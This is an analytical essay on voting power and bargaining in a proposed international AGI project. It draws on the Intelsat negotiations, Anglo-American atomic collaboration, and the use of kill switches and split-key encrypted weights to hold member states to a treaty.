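The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, measures this by applying the Shapley value to voting. If members come out in favour of a proposal one at a time, the member whose vote first makes it pass is pivotal. A member's index is the proportion of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. In the example, the largest country is pivotal in four of the six orders and each of the others in one, so their indices are 67%, 17% and 17%.

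The founders of the European Economic Community gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal that needed a qualified majority passed with 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could decide the outcome only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. Luxembourg therefore had a power index of zero, despite having 6% of the votes.

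The index treats every order as equally likely, but in practice friendly countries tend to vote together. A member whose friends always win may also be content with little power of its own. The index shows what a voting rule allows, but predicting outcomes well also requires some knowledge of who sides with whom.

### How Europe and the United States negotiated Intelsat

Intelsat is the most complete precedent for an American-led project in which allies had votes, and MacAskill used it as his model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces it to May 1961, when President Kennedy asked Congress to support a global communications satellite system. In 1962 Congress set up the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of 15, and told it to build the system with other nations.

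The United States did not need its allies' technology. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any other government had signed. But American officials needed foreign ground stations and an international agreement on radio frequencies. They also wanted a Cold War propaganda success, which they could hardly get by imposing a system on everyone else.

In February 1964 American diplomats prepared to meet a conference of 22 European governments in Rome. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) advised making the most of American bargaining power, which "may well be at its peak during the early years", while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat run the system in the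 meantime.

European governments had a poor fallback, because they had considered threatening to build a rival system and concluded that they couldn't. They could still refuse to negotiate separately. Comsat wanted to talk to each country, or at most to a small group, and the State Department proposed a series of bilateral meetings. Ambassador Ortona replied for the European conference that its members were "determined to negotiate in common". In March, Abram Chayes reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that Comsat might now realise that bilateral talks were impossible. A week later he told the Europeans that an American delegation would come to meet them.

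The memorandum shows that Comsat resisted the idea of a single European bloc until it had little choice. Forethought's history may well be right that the result suited the United States, because dealing with one bloc was faster than holding separate talks. Washington also insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Delegates from 17 countries settled the terms in Washington between 21 and 24 July 1964, according to *International Satellite Communications and the Law*, and governments began signing on 20 August.

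### The voting rules of 1964

The agreement gave each member a quota, which set its share of the costs, ownership and votes on the governing committee. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of telephone traffic. They counted long-distance domestic calls as well as international ones, which raised the American share by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. At talks in Geneva that June, Soviet officials asked why the calculation took so little account of television, according to a US State Department telegram.

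The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) lists the quotas.

| Member | Quota |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
| Britain | 8.4% |
| France | 6.1% |
| West Germany | 6.1% |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9% together |
| Canada | 3.75% |
| Australia | 2.75% |
| Japan | 2.0% |

Newcomers could take no more than 17% in total, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion. The United States would therefore keep at least 83% of its original 61%, or 50.6%. Forethought's history gives the original share as 60.1% and the floor as 50.5%, but a 60.1% share could have shrunk to 49.9%, so the guaranteed American majority must have been based on the annex's figure of 61%.

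The committee tried to act unanimously. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. But the United States could not meet alone, because a quorum required other members who together held at least 8.5 votes. For fourteen kinds of decision, it also needed the support of others with at least 12.5 votes. These covered the type of satellite system, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches, the terms for new members, the committee's rules of procedure and the fee Comsat earned as manager. If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the requirement dropped from 12.5 votes to 8.5 for the choice of the global system, and for particular budget items, contracts and launches needed to build it.

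Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5. The United States could therefore outlast a European refusal on those matters if all three voted with it.

| Member | Share of votes | Power on ordinary matters | Power on the fourteen matters | Power after 60 days, where the lower number applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 100% | 50% | 55% |
| Europe, voting as one | 30.5% | 0% | 50% | 30% |
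| Canada, Australia, Japan | 8.5% together | 0% | 0% | 5% each |

The last three columns give the Shapley–Shubik index. On the fourteen matters, a united Europe had half as many votes as the United States but equal power. If the European members had voted separately, the United States would have had about two thirds of the power and Europe roughly a quarter, according to an approximate calculation. A European refusal lost two fifths of its force after two months.

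Europe's veto was also easy to lose. With the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, the United States was only 4 votes short of the 12.5 it needed from other members, so winning over Britain, France or West Germany would have been enough. The veto Europe won in 1964 weakened further as new members joined. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan in giving the United States the votes it needed, without any European support.

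Forethought's history reports that the committee took most of its decisions unanimously. That record does not show how much the European veto mattered, because the Americans may have adjusted their proposals to avoid a fight, or the Europeans may have seen no point in opposing a partner with 61% of the votes and all the rockets. Comsat also had influence outside the votes, since it drew up the budgets, recommended the technology and picked the contractors.

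### The renegotiation of 1969–1973

The 1964 agreement was temporary. It required the committee to report on a permanent organisation by 1 January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so a later negotiation would favour Europe. The Americans agreed to renegotiate in exchange for early control, and tried to prolong the interim period as much as they could. They cared most about the first decisions, particularly the choice to use satellites in high, fixed positions, which could serve developing countries cheaply.

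Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, the year the new talks began. The conference met in 1969 and 1970 without settling the main disputes. A former participant told the COMSAT History Project that the breakthrough came in May 1970, when the Japanese and Australian delegations put together a package of solutions. Washington had brought both countries in as a counterweight to Europe, but they ended up as go-betweens. The conference agreed on a text in May 1971.

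The new treaty, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect on 12 February 1973, more than three years after the target date in the interim agreement. Until then the old rules stayed in force. Two thirds of the members, together holding two thirds of the quotas, had to approve the change. The United States held more than half the quotas, so it could have kept the old rules indefinitely by refusing to sign.

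The United States signed anyway and gave up its power to block decisions alone. Votes on the new board of governors depended on how much each member used the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them, and the other governors split any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either four or more governors with at least two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. The first route required American support unless the American share fell to a third or less, but the second did not, so the United States needed at least three allies on the board to block a decision.

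With 20 governors, the United States at the 40% limit, and the others holding equal votes, the American power index is exactly 40%. That matches its share of the votes and is down from 100% on ordinary matters. Comsat also lost its role managing the system, after a transition that lasted until 1979. In two other bodies, an assembly of governments and a meeting of investors, each member had one vote.

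Europe still depended on the United States to launch a regional satellite, which no vote controlled, because it had no launcher of its own until 1979. According to a US State Department record of talks with a European minister, Washington would promise launches as long as Intelsat's governing bodies did not find against the satellite, even if the United States had voted against it. If Intelsat did find against it, Washington promised nothing. The offer limited American discretion somewhat, but it also gave Intelsat's findings a force over Europe that they would not otherwise have had.

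Intelsat lost its near-monopoly in the 1980s and became a private company in 2001. Its early history supports the claim that a leader with an overwhelming lead may still grant allies real votes when it wants their consent for political reasons. Two differences affect how far this carries over to AI. The United States relies on allied chip suppliers now, whereas it did not rely on allied satellites then, so allies can ask for more. But the Europeans of 1964 could accept poor early terms because their position would improve with time, whereas a lead in AI may grow. MacAskill's draft treaty copies Intelsat's interim design and promises permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first. A promise to renegotiate once the leader has AGI is much weaker than the one Europe got, because by then the leader may have little reason to want anyone's consent.

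### The votes in MacAskill's proposal

In MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought in 2026, votes depend on equity. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to all countries in good standing, meaning those that have stopped training frontier models, and later members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would not join otherwise, and because a majority allows quick decisions.

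The plan does not specify how the eight divide their 15%. If they split it equally, each has 1.875%. If they split it by GDP, the Netherlands would end up with about 0.9%, and once investors had bought all the equity, it would fall below the 1% of investment that a country needs for a seat on the board, so the country that regulates ASML could have no representative there. The calculations below assume an equal split. They also assume that countries outside the project do not vote with their reserved 10%, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership.

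On ordinary decisions a simple majority is enough, so the United States decides alone. Its index is 100% and everyone else's is zero.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. MacAskill's main examples are the values that developers train the AI to follow, the release of a model's weights, and deployment. If only the founders have votes so far, and the two thirds refers to votes cast, the United States has 52 of the 67 votes, or 78%, and meets the first condition on its own. The other founders have only 22%, so the United States also has a veto. To meet the second condition, it needs the agreement of five of its eight allies.

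In a random order, the number of allies that come before the United States is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. The United States is pivotal if at least 5 allies come before it, which happens in four of the nine cases, or 44%. The allies share the other 56% equally, at 6.9% each. An ally with under 3% of the votes thus has more than twice that share of the power, and all of its power comes from the founders' majority.

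If the two-thirds requirement instead applies to all equity, including unsold shares, every founder has a veto until other voting members join. New Zealand's veto is then as strong as that of the United States. The founders together hold 67%, just above the 66.7% needed, and if any one of them refused, the rest would have at most 65.1%.

| Who votes on a major decision, and how they count two thirds | United States | Each founding ally | Buyer of the 23% |
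|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only, votes cast | 44% | 6.9% | – |
| Founders only, all equity | 11% | 11% | – |
| Founders and one country that bought the 23%, votes cast | 44% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Founders and one country that bought the 23%, all equity | 34% | 5.3% | 23% |

The last two rows show that the treaty's wording would decide whether a rich latecomer such as the European Union gained a great deal of influence from its investment or none. If the majority is measured against votes cast, the United States and any five allies already have more than two thirds, so the latecomer's 23% never makes a difference. If it is measured against all equity, the latecomer has more than four times the power of a founding ally.

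The plain-English draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out the founders' majority and requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. If members counted only votes cast, and only founders voted, the United States would have 78% of the vote. It could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty, removing a country from good standing and choosing which company builds the AI. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill presents the draft as a rough sketch and says he is surely wrong on many specifics, but it shows that leaving out one provision could remove all of an ally's formal influence.

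The founders' majority also makes alliances within the project very important. Any four allies can block a major decision. The eight allies happen to fall into two groups of four: the chip suppliers (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) and the other Five Eyes members (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

| Who votes together | United States | The four chip countries together | The four Five Eyes allies together |
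|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| The chip countries | 47% | 47% | 7% |
| Each group of four | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The Five Eyes allies with the United States | 80% with its allies | 20% | included with the United States |
| The Five Eyes allies with the United States, and the chip countries together | 50% with its allies | 50% | included with the United States |

If Britain and the others usually sided with Washington, the chip countries would have to vote together to have much influence, since the United States would need to win over only one of them. Europe was in the same position in 1964. Essential suppliers did better separately when dividing the project's value, because each could stop the project, but they gain by combining in these votes because none can block a decision alone.

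Intelsat's fourteen major decisions were mostly about money and technology, and included budgets, prices and contracts. MacAskill's list in the draft treaty covers deployment, the AI's values, intellectual property, enforcement and the choice of company, but not the annual budget or the location of new data centres. Allies would therefore have a say over what the AI does but very little over spending. The draft treaty also doesn't specify who would decide whether a disputed matter is a major decision. Under Intelsat's 1973 rules, the chairman of the board decided this, and two thirds of the governors, with one vote each, could overrule him.

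### Protection and deadlock

A veto protects its holder from decisions it cannot accept, but also lets it block decisions that everyone else needs. How much it does of each depends on how strict the voting rule is. Suppose the United States favours a proposal and each of its eight allies independently decides whether to approve it.

| Chance that each ally approves | Chance of passing with six of nine founders | Chance of passing with all nine |
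|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | 43% |
| 70% | 81% | 6% |
| 50% | 36% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 6% | Less than 0.01% |

Under unanimity, a proposal that nine allies in ten would support still fails more often than it passes. The six-of-nine rule lets nearly all such proposals through and stops most of those that the allies dislike. Real allies share intelligence and talk to each other, so their votes would be less independent than those in the table. Unanimity would therefore do somewhat better, but the gap between the two rules would still be large.

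Unanimity also lets members withhold their votes to win unrelated benefits. A founder with a veto could approve of a model's release and still refuse to vote for it until promised a data centre. When the United States needs only five of eight allies, it can turn to another if one asks for too much, as it can with the hosts that bid against each other. Under unanimity it has no such alternative, so a government may be tempted to trade its veto for benefits even on matters where the veto was meant to guard against danger.

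The danger of a deadlock depends on what happens when members cannot agree. If a project needs a supermajority to release a model's weights, deadlock keeps the weights secret. That is usually the safer outcome, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. A deadlock over withdrawing a faulty model would leave it running. The draft treaty makes the decision to deploy a model a major one. If stopping a deployed model counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could keep it running against the wishes of all eight allies. A safer design would make it hard to release a model and easy to suspend one, for instance by letting any three founders order a pause. However, three founders could then interrupt a service that hospitals and companies in the other countries depend on.

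Vetoes can also cause harmful delays. Intelsat's 60-day rule reduced this risk by weakening the veto over time, but only for decisions needed to get the satellites into orbit. The negotiators kept the full 12.5-vote requirement for charges, new members and rules of procedure, where waiting did little harm. An AI project could likewise let the veto over budgets and chip orders weaken over time. This would make less sense for deployment decisions, because a leader that knew the allies' veto would weaken after two months could just wait until then.

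The United States would probably see the founders' majority as its main concession in MacAskill's plan. If a rival were close behind, each delayed release would do the United States more harm, and the plan would give four allies the power to cause the delay. MacAskill answers that the project should have a lead large enough to allow pauses, partly through training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. If the lead is small, the veto becomes much harder to accept. He would also back the votes with shared keys and kill switches, because a vote against deployment would have little effect if one member controlled the machines.

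### Allies with no vote

Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and voting weighted partly by money, and objects that each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the United States to refuse any such arrangement. He thinks it more likely that the American government would make the decisions itself after notifying and consulting its allies and the companies involved.

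The allies would still have what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. They could reach agreements before joining, raise concerns as the work went on, and leave if they disliked the results. Belfield thinks this would limit the project to decisions that most members could more or less accept. He also thinks officials are less likely to make reckless decisions in secret if they must explain their plans and present evidence to allied governments. He compares the arrangement to the F-35, where allies have limited access and the United States benefits first and most.

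MacAskill's plan answers half of Belfield's objection, because a member with 52% of the votes cannot be outvoted on ordinary decisions. Both designs give the allies no formal power over those decisions. They differ only on major decisions, where the remaining objection is gridlock.

Recent American conduct fits Belfield's prediction better. Pax Silica gives its members no votes, and when Washington cut off Fable 5 it did not consult the governments that lost access. Intelsat is the main evidence on the other side, but the American government of 1964 wanted the world's goodwill more than the government of 2026 appears to. A crisis that made Washington urgently want allied money or chips could lead it to grant votes in exchange.

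An ally without a vote can still benefit from having a say if the treaty specifies what that includes. Intelsat's members had a right to any information their representatives needed to do their job, and could inspect the accounts of anyone who claimed expenses from the project. Such rights let a small member object before a decision instead of learning of it afterwards. A board seat would give a country most of these rights, even if its votes never changed a decision.

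A member's threat to leave is only as strong as the harm its exit would do to the remaining members. A member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, but it had to pay what it owed and a further sum towards contracts already signed, and the remaining members then took over its quota. They had no reason to fear Luxembourg's departure, and few members of an AI project would fear New Zealand's. A Dutch exit would do far more harm, because the project would need ASML.

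## Keeping the bargain after contributions are handed over

A member's threat to leave is strongest before the member has delivered anything. Once the others have its methods or money, they may be able to manage without it and can offer it worse terms. Economists call it hold-up when one side reopens the terms after the other has made a contribution it cannot take back.

In the earlier example, the leader and the supplier had fallbacks of 70 and 10 and split a project worth 100 into 80 and 20. Suppose the supplier contributes a better way of training models, which it explains to the leader's engineers on the first day. The leader can now do most of the work without the supplier, so its fallback rises to 88. The supplier's fallback drops to 4 because it has given its secret away. If the leader reopens the talks, Nash's formula gives it 92 and the supplier 8, which is less than the 10 the supplier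 would have had by staying out.

A supplier that expects this will not join, which leaves the leader with 70 instead of 80. The leader therefore has its own reason to make its promises hard to break, and a way of doing so would be worthwhile if it cost the two of them together less than the surplus of 20.

### Contributions made once and contributions that recur

The economist Raymond Vernon described the same problem in 1971 for mining and oil companies that invested abroad, and called it the obsolescing bargain. Before it invests, a company can choose between countries, so a government that wants the mine offers low taxes. After the company has sunk its shafts, it cannot move them, and if the mine does well, the early terms start to look too generous to the government. The government then raises taxes, demands a share or takes over the mine. A company that keeps bringing in better technology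 can keep its terms longer, because the government would lose the next delivery if it broke the deal.

In a joint AI project, the partners that pay for data centres abroad are in the same position as the mining company. The other partners' bargaining power after they contribute depends mostly on how often the project needs what they supply.

| Contribution | How often the project needs it | The partner's position after the first delivery |
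|---|---|---|
| Research methods | Once | Much weaker, since nobody can unlearn them |
| Cash | Once for each instalment | Weaker with each payment |
| Chips | With each new generation | Holds until the buyer finds another source |
| Servicing of chipmaking machines | Continuously | Holds |
| Access to a leading model over the internet | Continuously | Holds until the project has a good model of its own |
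| Land and electricity | Continuously | Stronger, because the chips are already there |

A recurring input protects its supplier only while the leader expects to keep needing it. Suppose the leader values an input at 5 a year and gives concessions in return that it values at 2 a year. In any year, the leader could take the delivery and withhold the concessions. It would gain 2, but the supplier would stop deliveries for good, and the leader would lose a net gain of 3 in every later year in which it still needed the input. If the leader discounts the future at 10% a year, it does better by keeping its word as long as the chance of still needing the input the next year is, in its view, at least 44% each year. Below that, it breaks the deal while it still depends on the supplier. New chip factories in Arizona could therefore weaken foreign suppliers' position before the factories produce anything.

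### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain's part in building the first atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a partner losing its bargaining position this way. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons other scientists had assumed. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb might be ready in two years. British scientists passed their findings to the United States, where the research effort was smaller and slower, and asked for little in return.

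That October President Roosevelt wrote to Churchill, suggesting the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill did not answer until December. British officials were unenthusiastic and said they doubted American security, although a Soviet spy had already obtained their own committee's report.

After the United States entered the war, its project was soon spending £8.75 million on research and development, about 20 times as much as Britain's. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little to offer in a merger. By then the United States had lost interest. The scientists who ran the American research persuaded Roosevelt in October to go on alone, and in December he limited the information shared with Britain to what it could use during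 the war. Britain stopped sending scientists, which slowed some American work, and the United States responded by ending the exchange altogether.

Britain's fallback was to build a bomb alone, which it judged a very poor option. The project would have taken about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel, and would probably have finished too late for the war in Europe. Officials unanimously advised approaching Washington again. Britain still had expertise to offer, since the Americans had decided by March 1943 that James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, and one or two other British scientists could help enough to justify telling them weapon secrets.

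Roosevelt and Churchill settled their dispute that August with the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and neither would use it against anyone else or give information to outsiders without the other's consent. The American president would decide how far Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the project. Scientists working on the same research would exchange information fully, but the committee had to approve arrangements for sharing information about large plants. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used such gaps in the agreement to keep British scientists away from much of the work.

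The right of consent was a large concession to such a weak partner, but the United States gave up little by granting it while both countries were fighting the same enemies. Britain used the right once, in July 1945, to agree to the bombing of Japan.

Churchill also wanted a promise for the years after the war. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), titled after Britain's code name for the project, provided that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Hardly any American official knew of this promise, and Roosevelt died in April 1945. When the British brought it up in June, the Americans could not find their copy because someone had filed it among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide.

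In November 1945 President Truman signed a new memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the Americans and the British soon disagreed about what those words meant. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to help with its plants. Truman replied that he had agreed to share basic science, not plant designs. American officials added that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which could have made it public.

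Congress, unaware of the wartime promises, passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. It barred officials from giving atomic secrets to any other country, and British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb.

Britain still had one input that the Americans needed repeatedly, uranium ore. Since July 1946 the two governments had split new ore equally. Britain had no plants to use its half, so it stockpiled about 3,200 tons while the American programme ran short. Senators who had learnt of the British right of consent wanted it abolished, and Washington decided to deal with both problems together. In November 1947 Senator Arthur Vandenberg said he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the American government did not get what it wanted, according to *Memorandum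 of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*.

British negotiators came to Washington under orders not to ship any of their ore. But in January 1948 they agreed to give the United States all the output of the Belgian Congo mines for two years, together with most of Britain's stockpile. The commitment on using the bomb was to have "no further force or effect", according to a State Department record. Britain kept its seats on the committee and got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, Lovett (1948) told members of Congress that "we stand to learn more than we give".

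Lovett was reporting to the people who had demanded these terms, so he had reason to stress how good they were. But Arneson, in an internal account, found that the United States consistently got most of the ore and shared less information than Britain wanted. It is less clear whether the threat to aid decided the matter. Forrestal recorded a conversation among Americans, and Lovett credited a different argument, that no Western country would be safe if American bomb production suffered.

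Britain's terms improved only after it had a better fallback. It tested its own bomb in October 1952, relying heavily on scientists who had worked on the American one. In 1958 Congress relaxed the law, and the two countries signed an agreement to share nuclear technology. The know-how its scientists took home helped Britain more than either of Roosevelt's promises.

Britain might have done better by accepting a joint project in 1941, when it had the most to offer, and could perhaps have asked for a plant in Canada. But a secret promise from a president would still have faced the same Congress in 1946, so the form of the promise mattered as much as its timing. An ally in an AI project would be safer with a treaty that Congress had approved than with one administration's promise.

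### When AI speeds up its own development

The British lost their lead in about a year because American money and staff grew so fast. AI could shift the balance between partners even faster if AI systems take over AI research. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill also co-wrote, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. The paper argues that once AI's share of research effort rivals the human share, total effort will grow at close to AI's rate, and the world could go through a century of technical progress in ten years or less.

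Research at Anthropic had sped up markedly by late 2026, though METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of that came from AI. If the trend continues, partners that contribute research methods and engineers will lose leverage first, because AI agents can already do much of that work. These partners will also have trouble improving their fallback because, as Leicht notes, Anthropic limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models. The longer this lasts, the more the leader's fallback improves and the partner's worsens.

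Suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines will probably keep their bargaining power for longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where researchers must wait for expensive experiments. A lithography machine takes time to design, build and test, however many AI agents work on it. These suppliers might even gain for a while from the extra demand for chips. They would lose their bargaining power if AI learned to design and run the factories too.

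If a leader keeps its word because it needs a supplier's future inputs, it might break its word well before that point, once it expects AI to replace the supplier soon. Its partners might not see the change coming, because a company can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a reporting system for a purely American project that would help here. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model showed one of a list of capabilities. A joint project could send the same reports to every founder, so that the allies learned of a jump in AI research ability when the leader did.

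Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" rests on a more hopeful view of the allies' position. Governments that believed AGI was close would fear losing all their power, and might make threats that seem unthinkable now, such as cutting off chip supplies, selling them to China instead, or forbidding their citizens to work on American projects. The plan would require little that hurts the United States, so the threats would not have to be very credible. If this is right, the allies' leverage will peak shortly before the leader stops needing them. Bargaining then would be dangerous, because the leader would know it could soon do without a deal. It makes more sense for allies to settle the terms early and hand over their contributions as late as they can.

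### Devices that hold members to their word

Britain had no physical means of enforcing its right of consent, because the United States built and kept the bombs. The two countries later shared physical control of the Thor nuclear missiles that the United States stationed in Britain from 1959. A launch needed a British officer and an American officer, each with a key. Several proposals would give the members of an AI project similar physical control.

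| Device | What it is meant to prevent | Position in 2026 | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in several member states | One state taking all the compute | Ordinary practice | Chips outside the project |
| Kill switches for all founders | One state running the data centres for itself | Each host can cut its own power; shared switches are only a proposal | Removing the switch before anyone uses it |
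| Encrypted weights with a split key | One state taking the finished model | Splitting keys is routine; protecting a running model from a state is unproven | Copying the model in use, or training another |
| Chips that need several approvals | One state using the chips after breaking the deal | A proposal built from existing parts | Tampering, or a back door |
| Contributions that nobody can reclaim | Members leaving for a better offer | Ordinary law and finance | Seizure, or a new law |

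**Data centres in several countries.** Forethought proposes putting half of the project's compute in the United States and half in the other founding countries. If the US government took over the project, it would lose the half abroad. The economist Oliver Williamson compared arrangements like this to an exchange of hostages, since each side holds something the other would hate to lose. But the compute abroad may not be valuable enough to deter a takeover, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips and a government ready to break a treaty could order them to replace what it lost.

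**Kill switches.** The same plan gives the leaders of all the founding members access to switches that shut down the data centres. Even if nobody uses them, the switches make going alone less attractive to the leader. In the example, handing over the method raised the leader's fallback to 88 and cut the supplier's share to 8. If a switch lowered that fallback to 64, Nash's formula would again give the leader 80 and the supplier 20.

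A host can always cut the power to a building on its own territory, but its partners would find it much harder to shut that building down from abroad. The host controls the cables, guards and staff, and could disconnect a remote off switch the day before it broke the agreement. Inspectors might notice soldiers disconnecting the switch, but they could not stop them. Using the switch would also be too late if the leader had already copied the model to other machines.

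If any founder could shut down the project alone, New Zealand could do so, and so could a hacker who got into New Zealand's systems. Suppose each of the nine founding governments has a 1% chance a year of triggering a shutdown by mistake, through a hack or out of spite. The project would then face about a 9% chance of a needless shutdown each year, and more than a third over five years. If a shutdown required two founders to act together, the yearly chance would fall to about 0.3%, provided that these events were independent.

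**Encrypted weights.** A thief could steal the model by copying its weights onto a few storage drives. Forethought therefore proposes to encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom (two thirds) must agree before anyone can decrypt them.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for sharing a key among several people, based on the fact that two points fix a straight line. Say the key is 7. Draw a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right, and give three people its heights after one, two and three steps: 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can redraw the line and read off where it starts. One person alone can't, because lines from every possible starting height pass through a single point. To require six people out of nine, the method uses a curve that takes six points to fix. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic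 that wraps around like a clock, so that fewer shares than required reveal nothing about the key.

Taken literally, the two-thirds rule would let six allies decrypt the model without the United States, even though the United States has a veto over major decisions if members count votes as a share of those cast. It would probably object. To make decryption match the voting rule, the project could split the key into two halves, both needed to decrypt the model, then give one to the United States and share the other among the eight allies so that any five can rebuild it.

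A harder problem is that a model has to be decrypted to run, which may be why Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible". Nvidia's recent data centre chips can keep a model encrypted until it is inside the chip's package. That stops a curious technician, but researchers with physical access have repeatedly broken similar protections on other processors, and a state that owned the data centre would have more time and money than they did. Users also have to trust Nvidia, which answers to the American government, the party the encryption is mostly meant to restrain.

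Encryption cannot stop the leader from training another model either. If the first model took three months to train on all the project's chips, a second would take six months on the American half. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate cited earlier, the same training would take two months a year later. Encryption would therefore delay a leader that knows the methods by only months, though that may be long enough for the allies to react.

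A chip could be built to do a fixed amount of work and then stop until enough project members gave digitally signed permission to continue. This would protect future computing as well as a finished model. Chips already check signatures on the software they load, and some signature schemes need several signers, but turning these parts into a lock that survives years in the hands of a hostile owner is much harder. Belfield places such on-chip features third among the steps towards controlling the chip trade, after a register of chips and random audits. Hastings-Woodhouse lists them among the technologies that a government project should explore.

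The length of each permission is a compromise, because a leader that breaks the deal can keep computing for up to 30 days on a 30-day permission, but a network failure could stop the project if permissions last only a day. Under a six-of-nine rule, four founders could refuse to renew until they got something unrelated in return, which is hold-up in the other direction. A leader could also tamper with the chips, press the manufacturer to build in a back door, or use chips that have no lock.

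**Contributions that nobody can reclaim.** The devices above mainly restrain the leader. Leicht worries more about the members of a project without the United States, because Washington would try to buy them off one at a time. He suggests that they commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in a form that a departing member could not recover, and limit how soon any member can withdraw its equity.

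Suppose a member pays in 10 and expects to receive 25 by staying. If it could get its 10 back on leaving, Washington would have to offer it just over 15 to leave. If it could not, Washington would have to offer more than 25. Governments can keep members from recovering their contributions by setting up a fund with strict rules on withdrawal, which requires no new technology. But a data centre stays on its host's territory whatever the contract says, and a new parliament can refuse to pay the next instalment.

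This protection also exposes the member to hold-up by its own partners. Once it has paid, it would rather accept any receipts above what it could get elsewhere than leave with nothing, so the others could cut its 25 substantially before it left. A government should therefore pay only after its votes and veto are in writing, and should insist that the largest member pay at the same time.

### Interim terms and the promise to renegotiate

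Contributing in stages limits what any member can lose. A partner that delivers a contribution of 40 in four parts of 10, and waits each time for the others to do what they promised, risks only 10 at a time. Belfield's pilot project and Forethought's staged sale of equity would both work this way. Stages work better for money and chips than for methods, because explaining half of an idea often reveals the rest. They protect a partner least after the last delivery, when the leader has no further contributions to lose by breaking its promises.

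Partners can apply the same caution to the treaty itself by signing an interim agreement and promising to renegotiate. The value of this depends mostly on which terms apply if the new talks fail. If the original terms continue, the supplier that has given away its method can refuse any change and keep its 20, provided the leader still honours the treaty. If the original terms expire, the supplier bargains again from its weaker position and gets 8. A country whose contribution loses value after delivery should therefore want the original terms to last until everyone agrees to replace them. A host government would prefer the terms to expire, because it will have more bargaining power once the data centres are full.

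Temporary terms can last a long time when they suit the stronger side. Intelsat's interim agreement kept the old rules in force until the new treaty took effect, which suited the United States. The Anglo-American arrangement of 1948 was also temporary on paper. Lovett called it "interim in character" and pointed out that it did not need the Senate's approval. It still governed relations when Arneson wrote his account in the 1950s.

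Forethought's draft treaty promises a renegotiation, but it could come as late as five years after AGI. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived. The draft does not specify what happens if the members cannot agree by that deadline. If a century of ordinary technical progress took only a decade, those five years would bring fifty years of it. The treaty would protect the allies better if it kept the founders' majority and the shared keys in force until two thirds of the founders voted to change them. It would also protect them better if it set the first review for a fixed date a year or two after signing, while the project was still waiting for its next delivery of chips.

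## Which shared AI institutions could be agreed

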